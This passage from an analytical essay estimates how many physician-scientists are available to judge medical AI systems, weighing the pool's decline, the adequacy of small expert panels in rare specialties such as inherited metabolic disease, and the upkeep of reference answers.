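| Bottom and top of the survey's interval | 16,800 to 27,300 |
| A fall of 9.4%, as in the AMA count from 2011 to 2020 | 19,500 |
| A fall of 27%, as in the AMA count from 1982 to 2020 | 15,800 |
| PhD scientists included, at three per doctor | 86,000 |

The count varies 28-fold depending on the definition, or 25-fold if the narrow figure is rounded up to 5,200. From 2011 to 2020 the count fell by less than a tenth, which is less than the survey's sampling error. The longer fall since 1982, measured from Garrison and Deschamps's figure for that year, is also small compared with the difference between definitions. At the 2011 to 2020 rate, the pool would take about 64 years to halve and about 140 years to shrink from the middle estimate to the narrow one.

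The test can't show that the decline is harmless, though, because the decline is a real loss of researchers, while changing the definition only changes who is counted. It does show that whether there are too few physician-scientists to judge medical AI depends on how much research experience a judge needs. If a doctor who does research one day a week is good enough, the pool is about 21,500 and the recent decline has made little difference to it. The pool was already small in 2011 if only full-time researchers are good enough.

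Doctors' willingness to take part probably also matters more than the decline in their numbers. When Bao and colleagues asked scientists to rate AI hypotheses based on their own papers, fewer than one scientist responded for every 18 preprints. If one in 18 of the 21,500 doctors agreed to judge, a developer would have about 1,200 judges. The pool would have to shrink by 94% to cause the same loss.

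On this evidence, shrinkage is not the main constraint on the supply of research-grade judges today. It could become one in small fields. If a field of 33 people shrank by a tenth, it would lose about three, possibly including the only expert on a particular enzyme. A slow decline is also hard to reverse because training takes so long. That is a good reason to train more physician-scientists, but doing so would do little for a developer who needs judges in the next few years.

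### Whether small panels are enough

A developer might object that these totals don't matter because evaluating medical AI takes very few people. OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 doctors, and eleven physicians scored the whole dataset that Buckley and colleagues used to train an automated grader. Once experts have written a rubric or a reference answer, an automated grader can apply it to any number of AI answers without further work from them.

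The arithmetic at first supports this objection. ABMS boards certify doctors in 38 specialties and 89 subspecialties, or 127 fields. Five judges in each would make 635 people, fewer than one in a thousand practising specialists. Even the narrow research pool would supply an average of 37 doctors per field. The requirement may be smaller still, because about a quarter of board-certified doctors hold at least two certificates and could cover two fields, and because some fields, such as healthcare administration, leadership and management, raise no diagnostic questions.

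But doctors are spread very unevenly across those fields. If the 189 certificate holders in inherited metabolic disease did research at the same rate as other doctors, about 26 would do some research, four would spend more than a tenth of their time on it, and one would spend more than half. For paediatric transplant hepatology, with 167 certificate holders, the corresponding numbers would be about 23, four and one. Research is probably more common in both fields, since their specialists tend to work in academic centres, but a panel of five full-time researchers could still be impossible to assemble.

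Research questions are also narrower than certificates. A doctor who studies OTC deficiency may be the wrong judge for a disease that affects how cells store fat, although the same certificate covers both. Well over 127 fields therefore need separate judges, though nobody has measured how many.

A developer also needs second opinions from people who did not write the rubric, because answer keys can be wrong, as in Humanity's Last Exam, and reusing a key repeats its errors. If five people wrote the criteria in each field and three others checked them, the total would rise only to about 1,000. But in inherited metabolic disease, those eight would be about a quarter of the 33 doctors estimated to do research. Many of the others may have trained with them or worked on the same studies, so finding three independent checkers could be harder than finding five people to write the criteria.

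Reference answers also go out of date as guidelines change and new tests or treatments appear. If a tenth of a test's still-current answers became outdated each year, 41% would be wrong after five years, and a grader using them would mark systems down for giving up-to-date answers. The original panel can fix this by reviewing its answers every year, so updating adds more to each judge's hours than to the number of judges needed. Of the replies, this is the weakest argument for a large pool. It affects headcounts mainly when a panel member retires from a field with few possible replacements.

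Research-grade questions have no settled answer to store. Experts can reuse some criteria, such as whether an experiment uses cells that make the enzyme in question, but a new proposal may have a flaw that no earlier rubric mentions. Someone then has to notice it, and the automated graders in Bao and colleagues' study were not reliable enough to do that alone.

For routine answers and for difficult diagnoses in large specialties, the pool of qualified doctors is hundreds or thousands of times larger than any panel a developer would need, so the objection holds. The replies are right about small specialties and many research-grade questions, where a field may have fewer independent experts than a careful evaluation requires.

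Those few experts are also busy with patients. In the 2019 survey, clinical geneticists worked an average of 50 hours a week, and 39% of their non-emergency patients waited more than three months for an appointment. Many of their institutions had clinical geneticist posts that had been vacant for more than three years.
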